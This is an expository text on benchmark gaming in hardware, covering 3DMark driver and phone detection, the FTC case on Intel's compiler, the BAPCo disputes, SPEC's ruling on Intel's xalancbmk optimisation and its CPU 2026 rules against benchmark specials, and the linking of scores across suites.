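The press release did not dispute the measurements, and Futuremark defended its decision to update the test. Neowin's *Futuremark backs down on Nvidia cheat claims* cites independent tests by ZDNet in which Nvidia's scores also fell, by 14% to 22%, with the updated version. Even without the inflated scores, Nvidia's chip was competitive, matching ATI's latest at higher image-quality settings.

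The Register suspected that Futuremark could not risk antagonising Nvidia, citing public comments by 3DMark's producer. Nobody outside the two companies knows what they said to each other, but Futuremark depended on card makers for fees and help designing its tests, so it had a strong reason to avoid a long fight with one of the largest.

Futuremark had withdrawn an accusation against an important company, but it kept the standard behind it. In September 2003, after talks with the main manufacturers, Futuremark (2003) banned drivers from detecting 3DMark "directly or indirectly", except where it approved detection to fix a hardware fault. It also banned optimisations based on data from the test. The new rules resembled SPEC's ban on recognising its programs and prohibited what the audit had called cheating.

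### Phones that ran faster for benchmarks

A phone maker controls both the driver and the processor's clock speed. Phones normally limit that speed to save power and avoid overheating, so a maker can raise a score by relaxing the limit during a test.

Klug and Shimpi's *Looking at CPU/GPU Benchmark Optimizations in Galaxy S 4* (July 2013) investigated Samsung's phone after a forum user noticed something odd. According to TechRadar's summary of the findings, the graphics processor ran at 480 MHz in normal use but at 533 MHz, 11% faster, in benchmarks such as GLBench and AnTuTu. This time the evidence included the phone's software, which named particular benchmarks and contained the label "BenchmarkBooster".

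Samsung replied that 533 MHz was the GPU's ordinary maximum speed, and that the phone reduced it to 480 MHz for certain games that might overload the phone during long sessions (quoted in Shimpi and Klug, 2013, *Update on GPU Optimizations in Galaxy S 4*). According to the original report, as quoted by AppleInsider, only specific benchmarks could use the top speed. Even if Samsung was right, the GPU ran more slowly in some games than in the benchmarks that people used to predict game performance. Samsung later settled a class action by American owners, so no court decided whether it had misled them.

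Benchmark owners can also delist a product, which means removing it from their rankings. In 2018 UL, a product-testing company that had bought Futuremark, delisted several Huawei phones. Huawei said in its defence that its software automatically adjusted performance to the task, and promised to let users switch on the high-performance mode themselves.

In a case from April 2026, UL ran two versions of 3DMark in its own laboratory on the REDMAGIC 11 Pro, a gaming phone from the Chinese company Nubia, after a YouTuber drew attention to the phone's unusual scores. One version was the public app, and the other was a renamed copy that neither the public nor manufacturers could get. UL Solutions' *3DMark delisting of REDMAGIC 11 Pro phones* (2026) reports that the public app's scores were up to 24% higher, although the tests were identical. Because this disguised test is private, manufacturers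 can't study it in advance the way they could with Futuremark's public update in 2003.

Nubia said it regarded benchmarks as a sign of what a phone could do under "controlled, high-load conditions", according to Android Authority's *These gaming phones got busted for cheating* (2026). It argued that users should decide how to balance power and heat. UL's rules allow a high-performance mode that stays off until the user turns it on. But on these phones, similar behaviour started automatically when 3DMark ran, and UL could not find a way to turn it off. In UL's tests, parts of the surface became hotter than 50°C.

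UL delisted the REDMAGIC 11 Pro and Pro+, which now appear without scores at the bottom of its list. This keeps the false scores out of UL's comparisons, but it doesn't force Nubia to change the phones or compensate anyone who bought one because of its score. An outsider prompted the investigation, as in the Nvidia and Samsung cases. Public access to a benchmark makes it easier to design products that recognise it, but it also gives many people a chance to notice when a product does so.

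### BAPCo and the case against Intel's compiler

The Business Applications Performance Corporation (BAPCo) is a non-profit consortium of technology companies, modelled on SPEC. Its SYSmark benchmark times a PC as it works through tasks in ordinary applications, such as Microsoft Office, and combines the results into an overall score. Using real applications should make the score relevant to office users, but their developers have already chosen the compilers.

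In December 2009 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused Intel of unlawfully protecting its monopoly in PC processors. Most of the case concerned discounts and threats to computer makers, but the FTC's *Complaint* (2009) also alleged deception about compilers and benchmarks. It said that around 2003, when AMD released its competitive Opteron processor, Intel redesigned its compiler to produce software that ran more slowly on other companies' chips.

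The compiler did not have to slow down every instruction to have this effect. FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment* (2010) explains that software from Intel's compiler could behave differently depending on who had made the processor. Suppose that an Intel chip and an AMD chip both support SSE3, a set of instructions that can speed up some calculations. A program might do the following:

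```
if Intel made the processor:
    use the SSE3 instructions
otherwise:
    use older, slower instructions
```

The AMD chip then runs the slower code even though it could run the faster code. A user who compares the two machines will probably blame the chip. AMD could have compiled the source code of one of SPEC's programs with a different compiler, but it could not do this with a benchmark supplied as a binary.

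The FTC alleged that Intel had not told benchmark organisations about the change and that it had affected several tests, including BAPCo's. It also accused Intel of promoting SYSmark 2007 as a measure of real-life use while knowing that this was misleading. In one document, Intel claimed a 27% productivity lead over an AMD processor. The FTC said the test did not reliably measure productivity and that its workloads "were manipulated" to favour Intel.

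Intel denied the charges. It said industry bodies had developed the benchmarks in a fair and open process, or third parties outside its control had made them. AMD had publicly endorsed SYSmark 2007. Intel also pointed out that the 27% claim came with a detailed description of both systems and advice to consult other sources.

Intel defended its compiler by arguing that when it first introduced some of the optimisations, AMD's chips lacked the instructions they required. It also said that its compiler consistently produced faster code for competitors' chips than other companies' compilers did. That would be a good reason for developers to use it, but it would not answer the FTC's main complaint, because a compiler can produce faster code for an AMD chip than any alternative and still leave out optimisations that would speed it up further.

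The case was settled in 2010 without a trial, so the allegations were never tested in court. The ten-year order required Intel to tell developers where its compiler reserved optimisations for its own chips, and to set aside $10 million for customers who had relied on its statements and wanted to recompile their software with another company's compiler.

Whenever Intel's advertisements cited a benchmark, the FTC also required a notice that the software "may have been optimized for performance only on Intel microprocessors". The notice named SYSmark and MobileMark, BAPCo's test for notebooks, as examples of performance tests. Short advertisements could give a web address instead.

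These were mainly duties to disclose. The order did not require Intel's compiler to treat all processors equally, or require BAPCo, which was not a party, to change SYSmark. A careful buyer would now know that a comparison might be unfair, but not by how much. Legal pressure was also slow. The complaint came about six years after the alleged change to the compiler.

### AMD, Nvidia and VIA leave BAPCo

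The dispute over SYSmark continued after the settlement. In June 2011, about ten months after the FTC published the terms, AMD refused to endorse the new SYSmark 2012 and resigned from BAPCo. Nvidia and VIA, a small processor maker, left at about the same time.

AMD objected to the choice and weighting of the workloads in SYSmark 2012. BAPCo marketed the suite as covering 18 applications and 390 measurements. CDRinfo's *AMD Will Not Endorse BAPCo's SYSmark 2012 Benchmark, BAPCo Responds* quotes AMD's claim that seven applications and less than 10% of the measurements dominated the overall score. AMD said the score depended too much on compressing files and converting scanned pages into text, which average users rarely do. It also said the suite virtually ignored the graphics processor.

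AMD had a commercial reason to want more graphics in the score. Walton (2011), in *AMD Resigns from BAPCo Over SYSmark 2012 Concerns*, noted that AMD's new chips easily beat Intel's in graphics and video. But he also found some support for AMD's complaint. SYSmark 2012 used Internet Explorer 8 and Firefox 3.6, although newer versions of both were available and could use the graphics processor to display web pages. Using the newer versions would have helped AMD, but it would also have made the suite more representative of computing in 2012.

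VIA also said that the tests did not reflect real use and called for a more open process. Nvidia gave no reason for leaving, so its departure is weak evidence for AMD's case, though Nvidia also sold graphics processors.

BAPCo replied that every member had one vote, that AMD had voted for more than 80% of the development milestones, and that BAPCo had supported every proposal AMD made for the suite. TechSpot reported that AMD accused BAPCo of threatening to expel it after a complaint in 2010. BAPCo denied making the threat and accused AMD of breaking its confidentiality agreement.

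The voting figures don't settle the argument, because AMD could have approved four-fifths of the milestones and still lost the few votes that determined the weights. Equal votes also give little protection to a company whose interests differ from those of most members. BAPCo's members included Dell, Hewlett-Packard and Lenovo, which bought processors from Intel, and the FTC had accused Intel of using discounts and threats to influence such companies. That is not evidence that anyone told them how to vote at BAPCo, but its deliberations were confidential, so outsiders could not easily judge whether the process had been fair.

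Intel would not comment on its competitor's decision. It told Williams (2011), in *AMD Rejects BAPCo's SYSmark 2012*, that it valued organisations such as BAPCo and that the industry needed to work together on meaningful benchmarks. Williams largely agreed with AMD, but he found it strange that AMD had not raised the same objections to SYSmark 2007. He had tested that suite on two Intel processors, the older QX9770 and the newer i7-965, and compared the scores with the time each took to finish work in real applications:

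| Test | QX9770 | i7-965 | Speed gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| SYSmark 2007, overall score | 213 | 212 | none |
| 3ds Max (3D graphics) | 262 seconds | 199 seconds | 32% |
| Lightroom 2 (photographs) | 110 seconds | 93 seconds | 18% |
| TMPGEnc Xpress (video) | 204 seconds | 156 seconds | 31% |
| ProShow Gold (slide shows) | 300 seconds | 216 seconds | 39% |

The comparison is not quite fair to SYSmark. Williams switched off the newer chip's Turbo mode for SYSmark but left it on for the applications, where it could raise the clock speed by up to 8%, too little to explain gains of 18% to 39%. His applications were also more demanding than most office work. Even so, SYSmark failed to show a large improvement that some users would have noticed. Its choice of workloads could therefore mislead buyers even when, as here, it put Intel at a disadvantage.

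Only Intel, AMD and VIA made x86 processors, the type Windows PCs then used. After the resignations, Intel was the only one of the three with a vote on how SYSmark compared their processors. Some reports wrongly said that Intel was the only chip maker left in BAPCo, but Samsung and Toshiba were still members.

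## Intel's compiler and SPEC's rule against benchmark specials

In February 2024, about fourteen years after the FTC's complaint, SPEC ruled that Intel's compiler had used advance knowledge of one program in the SPEC CPU 2017 suite, and added a note to more than 2,600 published results. SPEC wrote a much more detailed rule against benchmark specials for its 2026 suite.

### Advance knowledge of one program

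The program is a modified version of Xalan-C++, free software that converts documents from one format to another. According to SPEC's *523.xalancbmk_r*, it reads a document in XML, a format that labels each piece of data, and follows a stylesheet of conversion instructions to turn the document into a web page. SPEC calls the program 523.xalancbmk_r in the suite that measures throughput and 623.xalancbmk_s in the suite that measures speed.

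One of the results with the note came from the server maker xFusion. In the note, SPEC wrote that the compiler specifically improved this program "using a priori knowledge of the SPEC code and dataset", and that the transformation had "narrow applicability". SPEC did not explain what the compiler had changed, so outsiders have had to rely on its judgement of how narrow the optimisation was.

SPEC's objection covered the data as well as the code. Xalan is real software, so an optimisation that suits it might help its users. But *The Alberta Workloads for the SPEC CPU2017 Benchmark Suite* describes five further inputs that University of Alberta researchers created for Xalan, and reports that the program ran very differently from one input to another. An optimisation that depends on SPEC's own document may therefore do little for somebody who converts a different one.

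### How one optimisation reached 2,600 results

Server makers publish many of SPEC's results and often use Intel's compiler for machines with Intel processors. A single optimisation in that compiler could therefore raise the scores of Dell, HPE, xFusion and other companies that had no part in writing it.

Tom's Hardware's *Industry group invalidates 2,600 official Intel CPU benchmarks* cites the Linux news site Phoronix for the affected versions of the compiler, 2022.0 to 2023.0. Most of the results were for servers with Sapphire Rapids, Intel's fourth-generation Xeon processors. Some were for older chips; the processor in xFusion's server had been on sale since April 2021.

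ServeTheHome's *Over 2000 SPEC CPU 2017 Results Flagged for Compiler Optimization* (2024) describes a check of about 100 results. Those from the newer compiler version 2023.2.3 did not have the note, nor did any results for AMD's processors, which companies rarely test with Intel's compiler.

xFusion's result shows that SPEC's base rules were no protection. It was a base result, and xFusion used the same optimisation options for all four C++ programs in the suite, as the rules require. None of these options refers to xalancbmk. The special treatment was inside the compiler, so nobody had to switch it on for that program alone.

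xFusion may not have known about it. Somebody had compiled the programs on a different machine with a different Xeon processor. SPEC's rules allow this, and recognise that one person may compile the programs and pass them to others who run the test.

### A small change in the total and a large one in the program

TechRadar's *SPEC invalidates thousands of benchmark results* quotes Phoronix's estimate that the optimisation could raise the overall integer score by 9% in the speed suite and by around 4% in the throughput suite. Each suite has ten integer programs, and SPEC combines them with a geometric mean. If only one program becomes faster, its gain is the tenth power of the gain in the total:

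1.04^10 ≈ 1.48

1.09^10 ≈ 2.37

A 4% rise in the total therefore implies that xalancbmk became about 48% faster, and a 9% rise implies about 137%. Both figures depend on the accuracy of the estimated rises. If the throughput score actually rose by 3.5%, the program became 41% faster, and if it rose by 4.5%, the program became 55% faster.

SPEC (2022) lists a server with two Sapphire Rapids processors that used version 2022.1 of the compiler. Its total was 981 and its ratio on xalancbmk was 1,680. If the 4% estimate holds for this machine, the total would have been about 943 without the optimisation, and the xalancbmk ratio about 1,135.

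There is also direct evidence that the gain was large. ServeTheHome's *Impact of Intel Compiler Optimizations on SPEC CPU2017 Example* compares an HPE server that used the old compiler with a Dell server that used the new one. The Dell server had newer processors with the same number of cores, nearly the same core design and a higher clock speed. As expected, the Dell server was faster on nine of the ten programs, but it was much slower on xalancbmk.

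However, the size of a gain does not show whether it is legitimate. ServeTheHome's *The Case for Compilers* reports that a newer version of LLVM, an open-source compiler, raised one Nvidia system's floating-point throughput score on CPU 2026 by 7.9%. That is about twice the estimated effect of Intel's optimisation on the throughput score, but nobody accused LLVM's developers of cheating.

### A ruling after the next processor

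Intel accepted the decision, telling TechRadar that it respected SPEC's committee and was "focused on delivering real world workload performance". It did not say in this statement why the optimisation existed.

SPEC left the scores in its database "for historical reference", with the note beside them, and said it would publish no more results that used the optimisation. Several news reports said incorrectly that it had invalidated the results. SPEC did not calculate corrected totals, but it publishes every program's ratio, so a buyer can leave xalancbmk out. For xFusion's server, the geometric mean of all ten ratios is 385, and without xalancbmk it is 366.

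SPEC's ruling came too late to help buyers who had already used the old scores to choose servers. SPEC's *Dell Inc. PowerEdge MX760c (Intel Xeon Platinum 8468V)* (2022), for example, shows that Dell had tested a Sapphire Rapids server with version 2022.1 of the compiler by December 2022. Scores from that time had stood for about fourteen months when SPEC added its notes. By then, Intel had removed the optimisation from its compiler and released Emerald Rapids, the next generation of Xeon processors.

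It is unclear how SPEC found the optimisation. Morphy, in *Intel appears to have pulled a fast one on benchmark tests*, attributes the discovery to an internal audit, but SPEC's note does not confirm this. ServeTheHome suspected from the timing that SPEC had known for a while before it added the notes.

### Sun's compiler and two programs in CPU2000

Single programs had distorted SPEC's totals before. In March 2003 John McCalpin, a processor engineer at IBM, complained about the compiler of its competitor Sun. McCalpin (2003), in *Sun breaks another SPEC benchmark*, reported that Sun had sped up the program 179.art by a factor of 7.1 and had now sped up 171.swim by a factor of 4.6. The suite, part of SPEC CPU2000, had 14 floating-point programs, so the two gains together raised the total by 28%:

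(7.1 × 4.6)^(1/14) ≈ 1.28

The program 171.swim simulates shallow water on a square grid. It updates the whole grid at each time step, and most computers spend much of the run waiting for main memory. McCalpin could not see what Sun's compiler did, but he thought it probably used time-skewing, a technique he had studied. In time-skewing, the compiler reorders the work so that the program advances one part of the grid through many time steps while the data is in the cache. This resembles cache blocking, but it works across time steps as well as across the grid.

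McCalpin accepted that the technique was valid but doubted that the compiler could apply it to anything much different from 171.swim, such as a realistic ocean model with an irregular coastline. Programmers can write the same simulation in many ways, and a compiler needs separate analysis for each. He asked how many of these a compiler must handle before its optimisation stops being a benchmark special.

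IBM had faced the same question with its own compiler. McCalpin (2001), in *Has Sun broken SPECfp2k?*, describes a loop in 171.swim that adds up values so the user can check whether the simulation has gone wrong. The loop ran once every 800 steps in the previous suite. For CPU2000, SPEC made it run at every step and added an odd line that changed one of the arrays. The loop reads its data in an order that uses caches poorly. A compiler can normally fix this by swapping the inner and outer loops, but the extra line kept many compilers from determining that the swap was safe. Most of the affected machines took at least twice as long to run the program.

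A customer would have corrected the source code in a few minutes. SPEC's rules forbid testers to change it, so McCalpin had to persuade IBM's compiler team to add special analysis for loops of this form, which took far more work. The ban keeps sellers from rewriting the benchmark, but it also gives them a reason to build narrow optimisations into their compilers.

### SPEC's four tests

The rule SPEC cited against Intel's compiler required optimisations to improve performance for a class of programs larger than the benchmark suite. SPEC admitted in the same rule that it was sometimes hard to distinguish exactly between a legitimate optimisation that happens to help a benchmark and one that targets only the benchmark.

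SPEC tries to draw that line in its rules for CPU 2026. It defines a benchmark special as a performance method that is "artificially or narrowly tuned" to a SPEC benchmark and would not reasonably apply to real programs that other people wrote independently. For compilers, a method means a single optimisation together with the checks it needs to work. A company therefore cannot defend a narrow optimisation by bundling it with a useful one and pointing to their combined effect.

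SPEC then provides four tests:

- **Test A** identifies specials. A method meets it if SPEC-specific information, such as a program's name, triggers it. It also meets the test if the compiler contains parts of a benchmark's code or data, or if the method depends on information that could only have come from the benchmark before compilation.
- **Test B** clears legitimate methods. The method must speed up at least one independently written, real-world program, or a part of one, by more than 1.75%. The tester runs the program ten times with the method on and ten times with it off, and compares the medians.
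- **Test C** lists signs of a special, such as conditions so specific that no real program would reasonably meet them.
- **Test D** lists signs that a method is legitimate, such as an effect on very different pieces of code.

Under Test B, if a program takes a median of 100 seconds with the optimisation off, it has to finish in less than about 98.3 seconds with it on. The first two tests settle the matter only when they agree:

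| | Meets Test B | Does not meet Test B |
|---|---|---|
| Meets Test A | Judge by C and D | Special |
| Does not meet Test A | Not a special | Judge by C and D |

Test A allows some uses of the benchmark. Testers may try many combinations of compiler options to find the fastest. For peak results they may also use feedback-directed optimisation, in which they run the program on a training input and recompile it using the results. That technique differs from what SPEC found in Intel's compiler, because SPEC supplies the training input separately from the data for the timed run, and customers can do the same with their own software.

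The definition also covers "magic numbers", fixed values that engineers build into an optimisation. For example, a compiler might copy out the body of a loop only if the body has fewer than 40 instructions. The engineers may have picked 40 because an important SPEC loop has 39. Under Test D, it counts in their favour if 40, or a similar number with much the same effect, is close to the best choice for at least one real program. They do not have to prove that they ignored SPEC's programs when they picked the number.

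### Cache blocking and a name check under the tests

Cache blocking, the technique behind the matrix300 scores, easily satisfies SPEC's rule. A compiler can recognise a suitable loop from its structure without using the benchmark's name or data, so Test A does not apply. Many real programs multiply matrices. Matrix300 became 7.3 times as fast on IBM's machine. With the same speedup, matrix multiplication needs to take up only about 2% of a program's running time for the whole program to exceed the threshold in Test B. A compiler may also choose the block size to suit the processor's cache, because SPEC allows compilers to check the hardware.

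SPEC's new rule would thus have permitted the matrix300 speedup. SPEC instead has to limit the effect of such gains through its choice of programs. CPU 2026 has 14 integer programs in its throughput suite, so a 48% gain on one would raise the overall score by 2.8%, compared with 4% in a suite of ten.

Suppose a compiler looks for the name 707.ntest_r, one version of SPEC's Othello program, and then stores the board in a faster way. The name check meets Test A. It also keeps the method from working on anyone else's program, so the method cannot meet Test B and is a special.

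The engineers could remove the name check and let the compiler use the faster storage wherever its analysis shows this is safe. If another game program then gained 2%, the new method would pass. SPEC's rules allow it to require a tester to make an optimisation more general in this way.

Intel's optimisation is harder to classify under the new rule. Advance knowledge of the code and data sounds like a clear case of Test A. If Intel could show one independent program that gained more than 1.75%, Tests A and B would conflict, and SPEC's committee would have to weigh the signs in Tests C and D.

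### What the committee still has to judge

Under Test B, the answer to McCalpin's question is surprisingly generous, because one program, or even part of one, is enough. A compiler team can search a huge amount of open-source software for a suitable piece of code, so an optimisation written for SPEC's benchmarks could pass because of a single lucky find. SPEC reserves the right to review cases in which a method appears to fit the definition of a special but meets Test B.

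The test could also be too strict for some useful optimisations, because SPEC must be able to examine the source code and inputs of any program that a company offers as evidence. A bank may benefit greatly from an optimisation but refuse to share its software. The company submitting the evidence would then have to rely on Test D, where SPEC also accepts demonstration programs but gives them less weight than real ones.

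Under tests C and D, the committee has to judge what would "reasonably" happen in a real program, without a points system or minimum number of signs. The TPC's council does the same under its own ban on benchmark specials. IBM's extra analysis for 171.swim would be a difficult case because swapping loops helps many programs, but few contain a line like the one SPEC added. The decision would depend on whether the committee treats the analysis as part of loop swapping or as a separate method.

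In Test D, one sign in a method's favour is that a community compiler has accepted it, because the developers of an open-source project have then examined the code and agreed to maintain it. They can make mistakes, but most have less reason than a processor's maker to care about the processor's SPEC scores.

Even with these gaps, the new rule clearly improves on the old one. A company can measure the effect of its optimisation before it publishes a score, and a competitor can repeat the measurement. Both must be able to switch the optimisation off to do this. An AI developer cannot similarly switch off the effect of test questions that a model saw in training.

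### Peer review and the honest tester

SPEC has no auditors like the TPC's, and it lists honesty among its assumptions about testers. A committee of members reviews each result submitted for SPEC's website before publication. Colfax's *SPEC Benchmarks* (2024) lists Intel, AMD, Dell, HPE and Lenovo among the members, so the reviewers may be a company's competitors, suppliers or customers. AMD has a strong incentive to find faults in results for Intel's processors. Dell and HPE have a weaker one, because they sell servers with those processors and Intel's compiler raised their own scores.

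Companies can skip the review and publish their results elsewhere, but they must still follow the rules. Any SPEC member can then demand the complete result file, which the company must supply within ten working days, and its contents become public. In SPEC's example, a company advertises a score of 1,000, and the file shows that its machine needed 50 chips. A competitor may then point out that its own machine scores 999 with 25.

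This works well for anything the file discloses, such as the number of chips or the compiler options. Intel's optimisation did not appear in the file, and more than 2,600 results entered SPEC's database. Repeating the test would not have exposed it, because anyone using the same server and compiler would have got much the same score.

The problem could arise even when the tester was honest. SPEC describes the person who runs the test as the most important audience for its rules, but an engineer at a server company could follow every instruction without knowing what Intel had built into the compiler. A TPC-style auditor might have missed it too, unless the audit included the machine code that the compiler produced.

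Comparing results from different compilers is a more promising check, but few outsiders run the suite. A single run can take several hours even on a fast desktop processor. Chips and Cheese (2024), a website about processor design, considered running it because AnandTech had closed and no larger site seemed to have taken over the testing.

Results for CPU 2026 now state what kind of compiler the tester used. For example, SPEC (2026) lists the Intel compiler used on a Xeon server from June 2026 as "Vendor". If somebody tests the same server with a community compiler, readers can compare the two results program by program. A large gap on one program would give reviewers a good reason to examine the machine code, but it would not prove that Intel's compiler contains a special, because the compiler may be better for legitimate reasons.

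## Keeping scores comparable over decades

SPEC's rule against benchmark specials protects comparisons within one suite. Comparing a machine from 1990 with one from 2026 is harder, because no SPEC suite has gone eleven years without a successor. SPEC replaces its programs every few years so that they resemble current software, while the TOP500 project, which ranks the fastest supercomputers, has used the same task since 1993 and lets testers make it larger as computers become more powerful.

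### Seven suites since 1989

Most of the release dates below come from SPEC's list of its suites. WikiChip, an online encyclopaedia of processors, is the source for the CPU 2017 reference machine.

| Suite | Released | Years until the next | Benchmarks | Reference machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPEC89 | October 1989 | 2.3 | 10 | VAX-11/780 |
| SPEC92 | January 1992 | 3.6 | 20 | VAX-11/780 |
| SPEC95 | August 1995 | 4.3 | 18 | Sun SPARCstation 10/40 |
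| CPU 2000 | December 1999 | 6.7 | 26 | Sun Ultra 5 |
| CPU 2006 | August 2006 | 10.8 | 29 | Sun Ultra Enterprise 2 |
| CPU 2017 | June 2017 | 8.9 | 43 | Sun Fire V490 |
| CPU 2026 | May 2026 | | 52 | Lenovo ThinkSystem HR330A |

The jump from 29 benchmarks to 43 overstates the growth, because from 2017 SPEC counted the speed and throughput versions of a program separately.

The first suite lasted little more than two years, mainly because of matrix300. Later suites lasted longer but aged in similar ways. Faster machines finished the programs too quickly, and caches grew large enough to hold data that SPEC had chosen to test main memory. SPEC95, CPU 2000 and CPU 2006 therefore each brought longer runs and more data. CPU 2017 also responded to chipmakers adding more cores (independent processing units) to each chip because clock speeds had almost stopped rising. ServeTheHome's *SPEC Consortium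 Releases SPEC CPU 2026 Benchmark Suite* finds no comparable shift between 2017 and 2026, so the newest suite mostly updates the software.

### Choosing the programs for CPU 2026

From February 2020 to March 2023, SPEC asked outsiders to propose programs. *SPEC CPU* (Madhav, Lee and colleagues, 2026), the committee's own account of the suite, reports that this search produced 33 candidates, of which 29 survived the first round of adaptation and 24 reached the final suite. The committee considered more than 70 candidates from all sources and selected 38 applications (SPEC, 2026). Fourteen of the 38 have both a speed and a throughput version, which brings the total to 52 benchmarks.

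The committee changes each program so that every machine does the same work. For example, it replaces random numbers with a fixed sequence and removes code written for one make of processor. This is difficult with some programs, as it was with the chip-layout program Timberwolf in 1989. Gmsh, which divides shapes into small pieces for engineering calculations, refined its result in rounds, and the number of rounds could vary by 30% between systems. SPEC switched off the refinement phase and kept the program. It rejected HiGHS, which finds the best solution to a planning problem, because only a trivial problem would have guaranteed that every machine did the same work.

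SPEC was able to include MiniZinc, which searches for solutions that satisfy a set of conditions, as a benchmark by giving it problems that have no solution. Every machine then has to search all the possibilities, so none can finish early by finding an answer through luck.

SPEC excluded two popular AI programs on the same principles: llama.cpp, which runs language models, and whisper.cpp, which transcribes speech. In normal use, both depend on code written by hand for particular processors. When SPEC replaced this code with a portable version, the programs spent 95% of their time in one inefficient loop. A compiler team could have sped up that loop enormously without helping anyone who uses the real programs, much as happened with matrix300.

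Llama.cpp's output was also hard to verify across systems. SPEC could force every machine to do the same work only by recording the model's output in advance and feeding it back during the run, which made the test even less realistic. SPEC still classifies three of the chosen applications as artificial intelligence: the Othello program, the translation program Marian, and the chess engine Stockfish, which includes a neural network.

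Because its code must be portable, the suite leaves out some of the software that developers tune most carefully to the hardware, including common encryption and video programs. Madhav and colleagues write that the committee may allow optional processor-specific libraries in future suites.

SPEC also dropped Perl, the video encoder x264 and the graphics program Blender, all of which were in CPU 2017. Xalan, which Intel's compiler had targeted, is gone too. Other programs, such as the GCC compiler, remain, but SPEC gave them new data or newer source code, so even benchmarks with the same name can perform differently.

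Two of the changes reduce the benefit of gaming. The suite has more benchmarks, so each has less effect on the overall score. SPEC also runs more of the programs on several inputs, so an optimisation that suits one input may not help with the others.

A separate study, *SPEC CPU2026* (2026), measured the suite on nine platforms. It found that the programs execute more instructions, use more memory and put more pressure on the processor's instruction cache than those of CPU 2017. They resemble basic data-centre software but differ from MLPerf's tests of running AI models. The researchers had helped SPEC analyse candidate programs, so the study was not fully independent.

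### The six-month handover

SPEC released CPU 2026 on 5 May 2026, when its website held more than 51,000 results for CPU 2017. Until 10 August, companies could submit results for either suite. For the next twelve weeks, SPEC published a CPU 2017 result only together with a CPU 2026 result for the same configuration. For throughput results, the tester also had to run the same number of copies on both suites. SPEC stopped accepting CPU 2017 results on 2 November and retired the suite on 17 November, as it confirms on the suite's page. Earlier handovers took about as long. SPEC's *Retired Benchmarks* shows that CPU 2000 and CPU 2006 each ended six or seven months after their successors appeared.

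SPEC said it required joint reporting so that its website would fill with results for the new suite. A suite is of little use to buyers until they can look up results for the machines they are considering.

Joint reporting also makes it harder for sellers to keep quoting old scores because they are higher, as sellers did with SPEC89 in 1992. CPU 2026 scores are also lower than CPU 2017 scores, partly because the new reference machine is faster. Sellers can still publish CPU 2017 scores outside SPEC's website, but they must plainly disclose that SPEC has retired the suite. In July, *Nvidia deep dives Vera CPU for AI data centers* (Roach, 2026) reported that Nvidia had already released CPU 2026 scores for its new processor.

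### Why SPEC offers no conversion formula

Buyers can't convert scores on the old suite to scores on the new one by dividing by a fixed number. The two suites use different programs and data that stress different parts of the hardware, and machines have different strengths. SPEC tested machines on both suites and found that those with high scores on one often had high scores on the other, but the correlation was "far from perfect".

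ServeTheHome made unofficial runs of the CPU 2017 and CPU 2026 throughput suites on three machines, using a community compiler and one copy of each program. On the integer programs, the machines' CPU 2026 scores were 55% to 58% of their CPU 2017 scores, so a single conversion factor would have worked fairly well. On the floating-point programs, the figure was 54% for an Intel machine and 46% for an Nvidia one, so converting an old score with the Intel ratio would give a result 17% higher than converting it with the Nvidia ratio.

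In 1992 the difference was even larger. In floating-point scores, one SPEC92 point was worth 1.68 SPEC89 points on IBM's POWERstation 560 but only 1.21 on Sun's SPARCstation 2. A conversion factor taken from IBM's machine would therefore have been 39% higher than one taken from Sun's.

### How textbooks reach a 50,000-fold gain

People who study the history of computing need scores that cover more years than any one suite does, so they link scores from different suites anyway. The best-known example is a chart in *Computer Architecture*, the standard textbook by John Hennessy and David Patterson. In the sixth edition, the chart shows the fastest processors of 2017 running SPEC's integer programs about 50,000 times as fast as the VAX-11/780 of 1978. It uses scaling factors to join five suites, from SPEC89 to CPU 2006.

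A small example with invented scores shows the method:

| Machine | Old suite | Middle suite | New suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | | |
| B | 50 | 10 | |
| C | 72 | 12 | |
| D | | 60 | 6 |
| E | | | 30 |

To compare E with A:

1. Find machines with scores on both the old and the middle suite. B gives a linking factor of 50 / 10 = 5, and C gives 72 / 12 = 6. Their geometric mean is about 5.5.
2. Do the same for the middle and the new suite. D gives 60 / 6 = 10.
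3. Multiply E's score by both factors: 30 × 10 × 5.5 = 1,650.

E therefore appears to be about 1,650 times as fast as A. Using only B as the link would have given 1,500, and using only C would have given 1,800.

The chain through B multiplies three comparisons. E is 5 times as fast as D on the new suite, D is 6 times as fast as B on the middle suite, and B is 50 times as fast as A on the old suite. The product is 1,500, but it is not the measured speedup of any program that ran on both A and E. Multiplying the ratios assumes that one machine's advantage over another is the same on every suite, which the IBM and Sun scores contradict.

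Errors in the factors multiply too. Linking the textbook's five suites takes four factors. If each were 10% too high, the total would be 46% too high (1.1^4 is about 1.46), and the true gain would be about 34,000. If the errors were random, some would cancel, and the total would typically be wrong by about 20%.

However, some of the errors are probably in the same direction. By the time SPEC replaces a suite, compiler teams have had years to tune for it, so the machines used to link the old suite to the new one are likely to have inflated scores on the old one. This makes the linking factor too large, which exaggerates the speed of every later machine in the chain. For example, Intel's optimisation for Xalan may have raised the integer speed score by 9%. A historian who used one of those results to link CPU 2017 to CPU 2026 would overstate the speed of all later machines by 9%.

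The 50,000-fold figure is still useful for describing long-run growth. Over 39 years, it equals 32% a year, while a 34,000-fold gain would equal 31%. The chain is much less reliable for comparing two machines a few years apart on either side of a change of suite, because an error of 10% could be as large as the difference between them.

The joint results of 2026 should make the next link between suites more reliable, because the conversion factor can be averaged over many machines instead of taken from one or two. But SPEC let companies use different compilers and tuning for the two suites, so the factor will partly reflect those differences. AI evaluators face related problems when they link capability tests.

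### LINPACK, one task that grows with the machine

The TOP500 project avoids linking factors by ranking computers on the same task in every list, Jack Dongarra's LINPACK benchmark. IT-Online reports that the list began in 1993 as a one-time exercise for a small conference in Mannheim, Germany. Its compilers produced a second list later that year and found the comparison so valuable that they have published a new list every June and November since.

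LINPACK solves n linear equations with n unknowns. With two unknowns, the equations might be:

2x + y = 5
x + 3y = 10

Subtracting half of the first equation from the second eliminates x and leaves 2.5y = 7.5, so y is 3 and x is 1. A computer does the same with millions of unknowns, eliminating one at a time. The first elimination changes about n² numbers, with one multiplication and one subtraction for each. The next one changes about (n − 1)² numbers, and so on. The number of operations is therefore about

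2 × (n² + (n − 1)² + … + 1) ≈ ⅔n³

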